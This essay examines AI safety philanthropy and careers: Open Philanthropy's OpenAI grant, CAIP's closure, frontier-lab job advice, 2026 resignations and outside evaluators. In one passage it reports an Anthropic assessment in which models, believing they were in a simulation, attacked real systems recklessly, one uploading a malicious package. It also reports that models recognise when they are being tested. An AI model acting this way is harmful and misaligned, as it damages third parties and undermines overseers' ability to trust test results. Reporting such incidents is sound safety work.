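OpenAI, founded in 2015, was still purely a nonprofit when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder instead proposed to give $10 million a year for three years in general support and have its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy got no shares, and it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

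Open Philanthropy thought that AI that could transform the world might arrive within 20 years. If it did, the laboratories building it would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted to be close to a laboratory that was openly trying to build such AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It decided, largely on the advice of its technical advisers, that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted these criteria best. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

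Open Philanthropy had one important disagreement with OpenAI, which at its launch had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought laboratories might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI later said it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy concluded that no clear disagreements remained. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

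Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. People can see the possible conflict of interest without understanding AI, by asking Goldman's question about experts' interests. Employees know a lot about their own laboratory, but they also have reasons to think well of it. Open Philanthropy did consult other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and the advisers were right that OpenAI would become important.

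### The board's power after 2017

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control so it could take money from investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with Daniela Amodei and several colleagues. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year.

On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had expected to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

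A law firm later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode shows that the directors could not remove a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor wanted to keep, but we can't infer from it whether the board could have stopped a dangerous project.

Granted AI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* reports that an agreement with regulators in October 2025 left the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in formal control of the company but eased the limits on investors' returns. The nonprofit's stake was then worth about $130 billion. According to Inside Philanthropy (2026), most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to hold to its mission.

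### Would governance advice have changed the grant?

Critics say that Open Philanthropy gave money and credibility to a laboratory that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI, and that its direct influence lasted only four years. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that a seat on its board was worth trying for. Microsoft's investment supports the first point, but Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by the partnership, and one of its own tests was whether the partnership would make concrete differences to what OpenAI did. OpenAI produced important safety research in those years, including early work on training models from human feedback, but this is weak evidence that the partnership made a difference, because Amodei and Christiano were working there before the grant.

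If the critics are right, Open Philanthropy mainly misjudged corporate governance and incentives. Its technical advisers could judge whether OpenAI was a leading laboratory, but they had no special knowledge of whether a nonprofit board could restrain a company once its staff and investors stood to make fortunes. A corporate lawyer might have asked who could remove directors, what Karnofsky could do if the other directors outvoted him, and whether OpenAI could change its structure without its donors' agreement. Open Philanthropy did not discuss these questions in its public explanation, though it said it could not convey all its thinking about the size of the grant.

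But the technical and corporate questions were connected. In 2018, Amodei and a colleague calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold over the three years of the grant. Anyone who expected such growth in 2017 could have predicted that donations wouldn't pay for it and that OpenAI would need investors to stay in front. Open Philanthropy could have used technical knowledge to foresee that the nonprofit was likely to change, but not to work out how to protect the board's power when it did.

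A lawyer's warning might also have seemed speculative in 2017, when OpenAI had no shareholders. Legal advice would probably have been more useful in 2019, when OpenAI was designing the new company and Karnofsky was on the board.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI systems, and to let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. In *Please Donate to CAIP*, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, writes that it hired three people who had each worked on Capitol Hill for at least a decade, and a computer science graduate who helped decide which models its proposed law should cover. It then tried to teach the political staff about AI and the AI people about politics. Green-Lowe is a lawyer who has programmed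 neural networks.

In May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations but did not raise enough, and CAIP had stopped operating by the time he finished a series of posts about its troubles that summer.

Green-Lowe published the rejection emails. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record too weak. It also said it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups, partly because donations to them get worse tax treatment. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, said it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, worried that CAIP was confusing unreliable AI with AI that might kill everyone. Green-Lowe denied this and pointed to articles in which CAIP had written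 plainly about extinction. None of the other organisations complained about CAIP's understanding of AI.

A former employee is more critical of CAIP, saying it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked some important skills, including technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The former employee at first put more of the blame on funders, but gave CAIP's own mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funding world.

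### Three researchers for every advocate

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts written under the name Mass_Driver, Green-Lowe argues that policy ideas don't spread or become law by themselves, and that the field has funded too many people to think of them and too few to take them to legislators. He says this has left "orphaned" policies, which researchers have proposed but nobody has drafted in detail or promoted in Congress.

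The Nucleic Acid Screening Act had got further than that but still had few active supporters. It would have spent $5 million on developing ways for laboratories to check who was buying synthetic DNA, so that terrorists couldn't order the ingredients of a weapon designed with AI. Green-Lowe says CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it, although it was fairly uncontroversial. More endorsements might have helped, but Congress passed unusually few bills of any kind in that session.

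To compare the numbers of researchers and advocates, Green-Lowe went through the websites of organisations working on AI policy in the United States, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as researchers, and those in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to the work they supported. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and people who recruit or train others for the field. His total was the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

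He didn't publish the list, because some organisations prefer not to be known for working on AI risk, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people. But he describes several of his choices in enough detail that readers can see what different choices would have produced.

| Method | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
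| Counting CAIP's ten staff, whom he left out, as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Assuming researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of full-time advocates | 182 | 66 | 2.8 |
| Adding 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Adding 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Researchers far outnumber advocates in every row, so the basic finding is probably sound for the organisations he examined. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also gives a ratio of about 3.6, but it seems to be repeating Green-Lowe's number. The post has some evidence of its own that few people are making the case. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks.

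The count doesn't determine the right balance between researchers and advocates. Green-Lowe suggests that the value of the field's policy work is roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If quality rises in proportion to the number of researchers, and power in proportion to the number of advocates, an even split of his 258 people would be best and would increase the product by 48%. This supports moving many people into advocacy, but not his further claim that advocates should outnumber researchers.

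He bases that claim on the idea that research is supporting work. A thousand builders can keep a surveyor busy, but two builders would gain more if the surveyor helped them build. He also thinks that researchers have already done the basic work the field needs. That may be true of the general case for regulation, but the fine-tuning rule in SB 1047 and the shutdown amendment in Britain both reached legislators with faults that took some technical knowledge to find. Green-Lowe mainly criticises abstract research, and he too wants more people to turn ideas into detailed bills, but those people would still need technical help.

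### Four researchers for every political expert

Green-Lowe blames the imbalance partly on who makes the grants. He read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of people who seemed to work on AI safety grants at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He focused on policy staff where he could. He counted someone as a political advocacy expert if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including a job persuading others to take a political position. He gave half credit to unclear cases and 15% to people with about a year's experience, such as a few internships.

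| Background | People | Credit as political experts | Credit as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear experience of political advocacy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear cases | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mostly research, or recent graduates | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

Nineteen divided by five is 3.8, which he rounds to "almost 4". This figure is much less reliable than his count of researchers and advocates. If the five unclear cases were all political experts, the ratio would fall to 2.2, and if they were all researchers, it would rise to 8.6. At least some of the unclear cases were jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. He also counted recent graduates as researchers and had to leave out SFF's anonymous evaluators. Still, whatever the weights, he found only one person in 31 who clearly had the experience he was looking for.

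Green-Lowe uses "researcher" to mean someone who mostly reads and writes long, abstract documents. Many of these people study policy and may know little about how models work, so his figures don't show that technical people have taken over grantmaking. In a discussion with a fund manager, he suggested hiring people from ordinary foundations to judge budgets, staffing and performance targets, and paying part-time advisers to assess the technical parts.

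It is also uncertain whether grantmakers' backgrounds explain their funding decisions. American donors can't deduct gifts to groups like CAIP, whose main activity is lobbying, and many foundations can't give to them at all. A badly run campaign can also make an issue partisan, while a poor research paper usually only wastes money. A funder staffed by former lobbyists would face the same tax rules and might worry even more about a badly run campaign.

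### Scoring grants by formula

Green-Lowe also found nobody working on AI safety grants who had made grants at a traditional foundation, and he suspects this is why these funders don't use written scoring systems. He urged Longview's AI team to learn from a colleague who had spent ten years running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation. Green-Lowe used to help run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a housing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many flats as it had promised. Applicants could see in advance how judges would score them and, if they lost, find out why. CAIP, by contrast, never learned how many meetings or changes to bills its funders had expected.

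One grantmaker objected that if advocates earned points for meetings, they would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of meetings and overrule silly totals. Such a system would help applicants, but points work for a housing programme because a flat is useful in itself. A meeting with a congressional aide matters only if it leads to a good law, which points can't measure.

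A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and went back to making the best qualitative judgements they could. Green-Lowe thinks even a rough estimate is better than none.

### Replies to the charge of political inexperience

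One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had helped to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and often talked to people at RAND, a large research institute. The commenter added that Open Philanthropy's relevant teams had only about ten people, so insisting on a veteran of politics would make hiring very hard. Green-Lowe answered that most people at those institutes write papers about which policies would be good. He wanted people who had run campaigns, served in government or persuaded particular politicians to do particular things.

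Open Philanthropy refused to fund CAIP, but it does support some advocacy. It recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies Congress on AI, and it wrote in its email that several groups were now doing good work.

The anonymous grantmaker in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, who had argued for hiring young people, gave three replies to critics like Green-Lowe:

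- Senior people in AI safety are scarce, and moving one into grantmaking usually means losing valuable work somewhere else.
- Funders have tried hiring experienced people from outside the field, and it hasn't always worked out.
- Political experience teaches less than one might expect, because advocates get weak and slow feedback. They often can't tell which of their actions worked, or whether a policy makes catastrophe less likely, and they disagree strongly with one another.

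The first two are reasonable, though a funder could work around the scarcity by hiring a political expert from outside AI safety and teaching them the field. CAIP tried this with its lobbyists. The grantmaker gives no figures for how many outsiders failed, so it is hard to know whether they failed more often than young recruits.

The experiences of CAIP and ControlAI provide some support for the third reply. CAIP's staff found that when they proposed a ban or pause on superintelligence, congressional aides stared blankly and soon ended the meeting, so they asked for audits instead. ControlAI's briefers in London were similarly warned about the word "extinction", but they used it anyway and collected more than 100 signatures. The groups worked in different countries, and ControlAI's statement didn't ask for a ban. Still, each had held well over a hundred meetings, and they reached opposite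 conclusions about how bold an advocate should be.

However, some political feedback is quick. A lobbyist soon learns whether an office returns calls, which aide the member of Congress listens to and whether a committee chair will let a bill move. This feedback doesn't show whether a law would prevent a catastrophe, but Open Philanthropy's stated doubts were about CAIP's skill at lobbying, which a former lobbyist would know how to assess.

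### What political knowledge could have changed

Someone with that background would have read CAIP's record differently from a researcher. Green-Lowe reports 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, but admits that even an unwelcome group can usually get one or two meetings with a junior aide. He gives more weight to the fact that senior staff kept meeting CAIP and asked for its advice. Three offices also accepted its changes to their draft bills, although none of those bills passed. He wouldn't name the offices because that would break Washington's rules of discretion. A grantmaker with friends on Capitol Hill could have asked them how much those changes mattered, and the answer might have saved CAIP or supported the decision not to fund it.

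SFF's evaluators, who had supported CAIP before, were in a weaker position. One evaluator told CAIP that they were not a "DC insider" and had mainly deferred to people who were. Green-Lowe thinks such advisers are often newcomers on their first congressional fellowship, whom grantmakers consult because they are friends. Choosing a good political adviser poses the same problem that Wentworth described with choosing programmers.

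The funders also seem to have relied heavily on reputation. In 2024, several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after half an hour on Zoom, but a year later, after its co-founder Thomas Larsen had left, hardly anyone would fund it. A commenter guessed that donors had trusted CAIP because they knew Larsen, and Green-Lowe agreed that his departure was a large part of the explanation. Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and preferred research and forecasting, so his departure is little evidence of how well the remaining lobbyists did their jobs.

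Another commenter warned small donors against rescuing an organisation that every major funder had turned down, arguing that those funders probably knew things they couldn't publish. This advice is sensible if the funders investigated separately, but some had told CAIP that they were relying on what third parties said, so several refusals may have rested on the same few opinions. Open Philanthropy hired an experienced political specialist in April 2025, shortly after making its final decision on CAIP.

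## Choosing whether to take a non-research job at a frontier AI company

Suppose someone who works in operations, policy, recruiting or communications wants to reduce the risks from AI, and a frontier AI company offers them a job. Like Open Philanthropy before its 2017 grant to OpenAI, this person has to judge a company from outside and decide whether helping it would do more good than harm. Being good at the work isn't enough to justify taking the job, because if the company is making the world more dangerous, a better recruiter does more harm.

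### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is "it's complicated". The organisation surveyed people it regards as experts and warns that they still dispute many of the arguments. It last revised the advice substantially in August 2024. Koehler (2024) explained in a forum post that events of the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more worried about these jobs, though it still thought some people should take them.

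The case for joining is that these companies do a lot of the important work on safety and security, and their staff have access to stronger models, more compute and more information than outsiders. A responsible company can also set an example. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on the safeguards it would need before building more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. Employees also learn a great deal and gain an impressive credential.

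However, most jobs at a frontier AI company help it build more powerful AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make that AI safe. Employees may also come to share their colleagues' views for social reasons, or find the pay too good to give up.

80,000 Hours gives fairly discouraging advice to people outside research. It recommends avoiding jobs in business, marketing, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. It is more positive about jobs writing the company's rules for releasing models safely, and about some governance and policy jobs, though it warns that a company's policy staff help shape the laws that will bind their employer. It adds in a footnote that an operations job can also help, for instance by improving coordination between a safety team and the rest of the company.

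80,000 Hours guesses that preventing the theft of a powerful model is useful regardless of how responsible the company is, but that communications work for an irresponsible company is not useful. A security engineer can therefore concentrate on the job itself, while a communications manager has to assess the whole company, including its leaders, plans and behaviour under commercial pressure. The communications manager also usually has less technical knowledge to help with that assessment.

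### The dispute over OpenAI's job listings

80,000 Hours also runs a job board. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* (Raemon, 2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 July 2024, argued that the board should stop listing any jobs at OpenAI, even on its safety teams. Raemon cited the company's secret agreements with departing staff and two waves of resignations by safety researchers, some of whom said they no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. Raemon accepted that a few people could still do good there, but thought they would need a plan, detailed knowledge of the company and an unusual ability to resist social pressure. Raemon expected such people to hear about jobs through their own contacts.

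The board's manager had lost confidence in OpenAI too, but replied that a listing was not an endorsement. After the news stories about OpenAI that spring, the board had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety roles. Another commenter, who had been complaining to 80,000 Hours for more than a year, pointed out that the board was still advertising 33 jobs at Anthropic.

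Much of the argument was about the job board's readers. One commenter said that OpenAI is the most famous AI company, so anyone who discovers its jobs only through 80,000 Hours is unlikely to contribute much to the company's safety work. A second commenter thought that listing the jobs would then do little good but also little harm, unless many readers were newcomers who ignored the warnings. A third suggested a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse, and said they might change their mind if a survey found that fewer than a tenth of readers took a listing as an endorsement.

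80,000 Hours kept the listings but rewrote its warnings twice, about a month apart. Raemon called this an improvement, though it fell well short of the original demand.

Most of this requires no technical knowledge to follow. The exception is Raemon's question to the manager about how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI created a job that did nothing for safety and put "alignment" in its title.

### Telling safety work from capability work and publicity

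Raemon's example was a researcher's job on OpenAI's Alignment Science team, whose duties included finding new ways to use language models in alignment research. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that the job was really to improve OpenAI's models, with token attention to safety. The manager relied on the team's stated purpose of making AI systems follow human intentions even when people can no longer supervise them directly, and said they would reconsider if the team's published research didn't match it.

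That test is sensible, but applying it takes conversational literacy, because someone has to read the research and judge whether it addresses how to control very capable systems or mainly makes today's product more pleasant to use. Often it does both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has helped developers control their models. It also made the models more useful, and 80,000 Hours says it arguably sped up the whole field.

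Non-research staff face this problem through the teams they support. A recruiter who hires for a safety team needs to know what the team does, and so does the operations manager who finds it office space and keeps its projects on schedule. Communications staff need to distinguish safety work from publicity. Explaining a new safety commitment is useful if the company keeps the commitment. If it doesn't, the press officer who explained it has helped the company look responsible and may have reassured a legislator who would otherwise have acted.

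Advice on which work is dangerous also goes out of date, and only someone who follows the technology will notice. In 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote that people generally saw fine-tuning and other work after a model's initial training as less likely to speed up progress than building larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that progress now depends increasingly on that later work, so a recruiter who hired for a fine-tuning team because it seemed safer would help speed it up.

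### An illustration with four pieces of evidence

An imaginary operations manager has offers from OpenAI and Anthropic and wants to know how far to trust each company. The manager has collected three real episodes and added an invented policy change, because both companies can rewrite their safety policies. The table sorts these four cases by what the manager would need in order to check them.

| Evidence | Basic literacy | Conversational literacy | Legal or inside knowledge |
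|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research | Why a research team needs compute | Whether the amount suited the research planned | How much the team received |
| OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements | Not needed | Not needed | What the contract forbade and whether a court would enforce it |
| A change to a published safety framework (invented) | What the company tests before release | Whether the new rule is weaker | Whether the law binds the company to the rule and whether staff follow it |
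| Anthropic's report on its cybersecurity incidents | What the models did and in what kind of test | Whether the evidence supports the company's explanation | What the full records of the tests contain |

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Several senior members of the team resigned in spring 2024, reportedly in part because OpenAI had not given them access to that compute, and the company then dissolved the team. The manager needs only basic literacy to see why this matters, since a team that studies large models can do little without the chips to run them. Basic literacy also helps the manager notice that the promise covered a fixed amount of compute, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. But even an outsider with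 deep technical knowledge could not have known in 2023 whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and the public found out only because people resigned.

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff promise not to criticise it. Commenters in the job-board dispute were especially angry that it had threatened shares that employees had already earned. The agreements also forbade anyone to mention that they existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry and seems to have released most former staff from their promises. Understanding the terms took no technical knowledge, and an employment lawyer could have explained them to an applicant, but only if the applicant had known to ask for them.

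The agreements also made other evidence less reliable. Raemon guessed that most of the first group of safety researchers to leave OpenAI had signed them. If so, an applicant in 2023 who noticed that these researchers rarely criticised the company had little reason to conclude that they had few complaints.

For the third row, suppose a company's framework used to require tests for dangerous abilities whenever its training compute had grown fourfold since the last tests. The new version requires them every six months, and a critic calls this a retreat. If the company's compute doubles every three months, it grows fourfold in six months, and the two rules require tests equally often. The new rule is weaker if compute grows faster and stricter if it grows more slowly. Basic literacy and a little arithmetic are enough to work this out. Someone with conversational literacy might add that a model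 can now gain abilities from later training or from more computing at inference, which might not trigger the old rule. The six-month rule would still require tests, so the change could be an improvement even at a company whose compute is growing quickly.

Only staff could say whether the company runs the tests on time when a launch is due, and it would take a lawyer to say whether a statute such as California's SB 53 holds the company to what it published. A company can also change a policy without breaking a promise. Raemon listed OpenAI's looser rules on military customers among its broken commitments, but amended the comment after a commenter called Habryka objected that OpenAI had never promised to turn such customers away.

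The last row covers tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined.

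With basic literacy, the manager can avoid reading this as just a faulty network connection or as a deliberate escape attempt by the models. Deciding whether "reckless" is the right word takes more than basic literacy. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, told Mills (2026) that models now recognise when researchers are testing them and reason about it. If models are used to being tested, they could plausibly have mistaken real systems for part of an exercise, which is worrying because they could make the same mistake in ordinary use. The finding on concealment depends on where Anthropic looked and how well it can follow what its models are doing, which Mills reports is getting harder.

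Goldman's question about interests is useful even to someone who can't assess the analysis. A company gains little by calling its own models misaligned, which makes the admission more believable. But a company that presents itself as the responsible one benefits from a reputation for candour, so the same document can be both good safety work and good publicity.

Two of the most damaging facts in the table, the missing compute and the secret agreements, came out because insiders talked. Technical literacy helped people understand the missing compute, but it would not have uncovered either fact. It matters most in the last two rows, where the company publishes a technical document and the reader has to decide how good it is.

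### Insiders who left and insiders who stayed

If technical knowledge settled the choice, the people who have most of it should agree. In autumn 2026 they plainly didn't.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working on initial model training there and at OpenAI. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes his public post, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, though he still has some in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

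Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", and he stayed. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed, and notes that he then published a plan to keep building.

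Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes colleagues who are terrified of what they are building. They feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on, but believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. He is joining the independent evaluator METR because he thinks governments won't find the will to slow development as long as outsiders can't see what is happening.

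David Robinson's job was closer to those of the applicants considered here. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and resigned in early October after three and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then finding and fixing problems guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted OpenAI to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

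Assessing Robinson's argument requires very little knowledge of machine learning. A manager from aviation or the chemical industry would know what a careful organisation does before a launch, and could ask OpenAI's staff whether OpenAI does the same. A good operations applicant may be able to judge this better than many researchers.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue work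 he loved.

Bengio has his own interest here, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says in the same letter that it lacks people like his readers. Someone who thought the companies hopeless would naturally found an alternative, so this interest doesn't refute him, but an applicant should weigh his appeal as they would any employer's.

People who know the arguments well have also moved the other way. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

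### What they disagree about

Coxon, Hubinger, Benton and Bengio broadly agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and that nobody is ready to prevent it. Technical literacy helps most in judging these two claims. Someone who doubts the danger altogether might have no objection to any job at these companies.

They disagree partly about how a company behaves when it is falling behind its competitors. Coxon had no example of Anthropic cutting corners, so he was predicting how the company would behave. Experience with other companies under pressure is at least as relevant to that prediction as experience training models.

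They also differ over what happens to the work if a conscientious person turns it down. In the job-board dispute, one commenter argued that OpenAI would fill its posts anyway, so it was better to have people there who care about safety. 80,000 Hours finds this weak. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and fast hiring suggests that it is short of good people. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *u* be the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and *g* how much more the applicant would get done than the next candidate, as a fraction. By accepting, the applicant adds

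*u* + (1 − *u*)*g*

of one person's work. With invented values of 20% for *u* and 10% for *g*, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The possibility of being replaced cuts the effect by nearly three quarters, but it can't turn harmful work into useful work. The formula leaves out what the next candidate would do instead, and it treats the work as the same whoever does it. Someone who would refuse to publish a misleading statement, for instance, changes the work itself.

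Technical knowledge helps in deciding whether the work is harmful, but not in estimating *u* and *g*, which an experienced recruiter would know more about than most researchers.

Some of the disagreement is moral. 80,000 Hours says that common sense gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if somebody else would do it. One commenter under Raemon's post wanted the whole industry stigmatised, arguing that a decade of trying to influence AI companies from inside had failed. Learning more about how Anthropic tests its models won't change such a view.

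The researchers' choices are also an imperfect guide for people in other jobs. Bengio's best reason to stay is access to a powerful model, which lets a safety researcher run experiments that would be impossible elsewhere but is less useful to a payroll manager. Benton could also take his research skill to an evaluator, an option that non-researchers lack. But the government institutes, think tanks and nonprofits on 80,000 Hours' list of alternatives also need people to run them.

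### Evaluators, scorecards and advisers

An applicant who can't judge a company alone can rely on someone else's judgement. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders much more information to judge them by. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as groups that would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

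These groups can see some of the material that applicants cannot, as listed in the table above, such as test records. A reader with basic technical literacy can learn a good deal from their reports by checking whether the evaluators received what they asked for, what they say they could not examine, and whether the company changed anything afterwards. The passages on whether a model's behaviour was reckless or deliberate require more technical knowledge, or help from someone who has it.

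The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound better than it is. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement and cannot stop a release. Newton writes that Anthropic hired METR to investigate its cybersecurity incidents. METR also works inside both companies, so it may miss the same kind of problem at each. Benton's move will give METR someone who knows Anthropic well, but he will also know many of the people it assesses. The evaluators also report on models and safeguards, not on whether an additional recruiter at Anthropic makes the world safer.

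Scorecards are quicker to use. 80,000 Hours recommends AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on criteria such as how well they can assess their models' risks and how they govern themselves. When 80,000 Hours wrote its advice, Anthropic had the highest overall score, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. But AI Lab Watch rates public behaviour, and a scorecard like it could not have marked OpenAI down for its secret agreements before they became public. A ranking also can't show whether even the best company is good enough to work for, so Bengio and Hubinger might agree on the ranking and still give opposite advice.

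80,000 Hours offers free one-on-one advice and introductions to people in the field. An adviser can consider details that general articles don't cover, such as the team, the manager and how long the applicant could live without a salary. 80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its main funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The connection has not obviously softened 80,000 Hours' advice, since it tells readers to avoid most jobs at these companies.

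Current employees know more about a company than any adviser, but 80,000 Hours points out that a company tends to select people who believe in its decisions. It suggests giving more weight to what a company spends than to what its staff say. Former employees are often franker, unless an agreement restricts what they can say. The operations manager in the illustration would probably learn most by asking two people from the same team, one who left and one who stayed, about the last time somebody objected to a launch.

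Advisers are also useful after the applicant has accepted. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks, and it warns that a job can change after someone starts. A recruiter might join to hire for a safety team and be filling product jobs a year later, with shares about to vest and most of their friends at the company. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping enough savings to quit and staying close to people outside the company who care about the same risks. Those friends can notice that the recruiter has stopped talking about the safety team, even if they don't know how a model works.

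## What hiring managers told MATS in 2024 and 2025

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs new researchers, whom it calls scholars or fellows, with experienced mentors for about three months, mostly in Berkeley and London. It also trains some new grantmakers for Coefficient Giving. It has twice asked people who hire for AI safety institutes and nonprofits, and for the safety teams at frontier AI companies, which skills they need.

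### How MATS ran the interviews

The 2024 study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, is by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues at MATS. They held 31 interviews, lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. They promised everyone anonymity and published a "distilled consensus" without saying who held which view. They wanted to check a common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders, and found it only partly true. The study covers only technical work because they weren't confident they had enough data on governance organisations.

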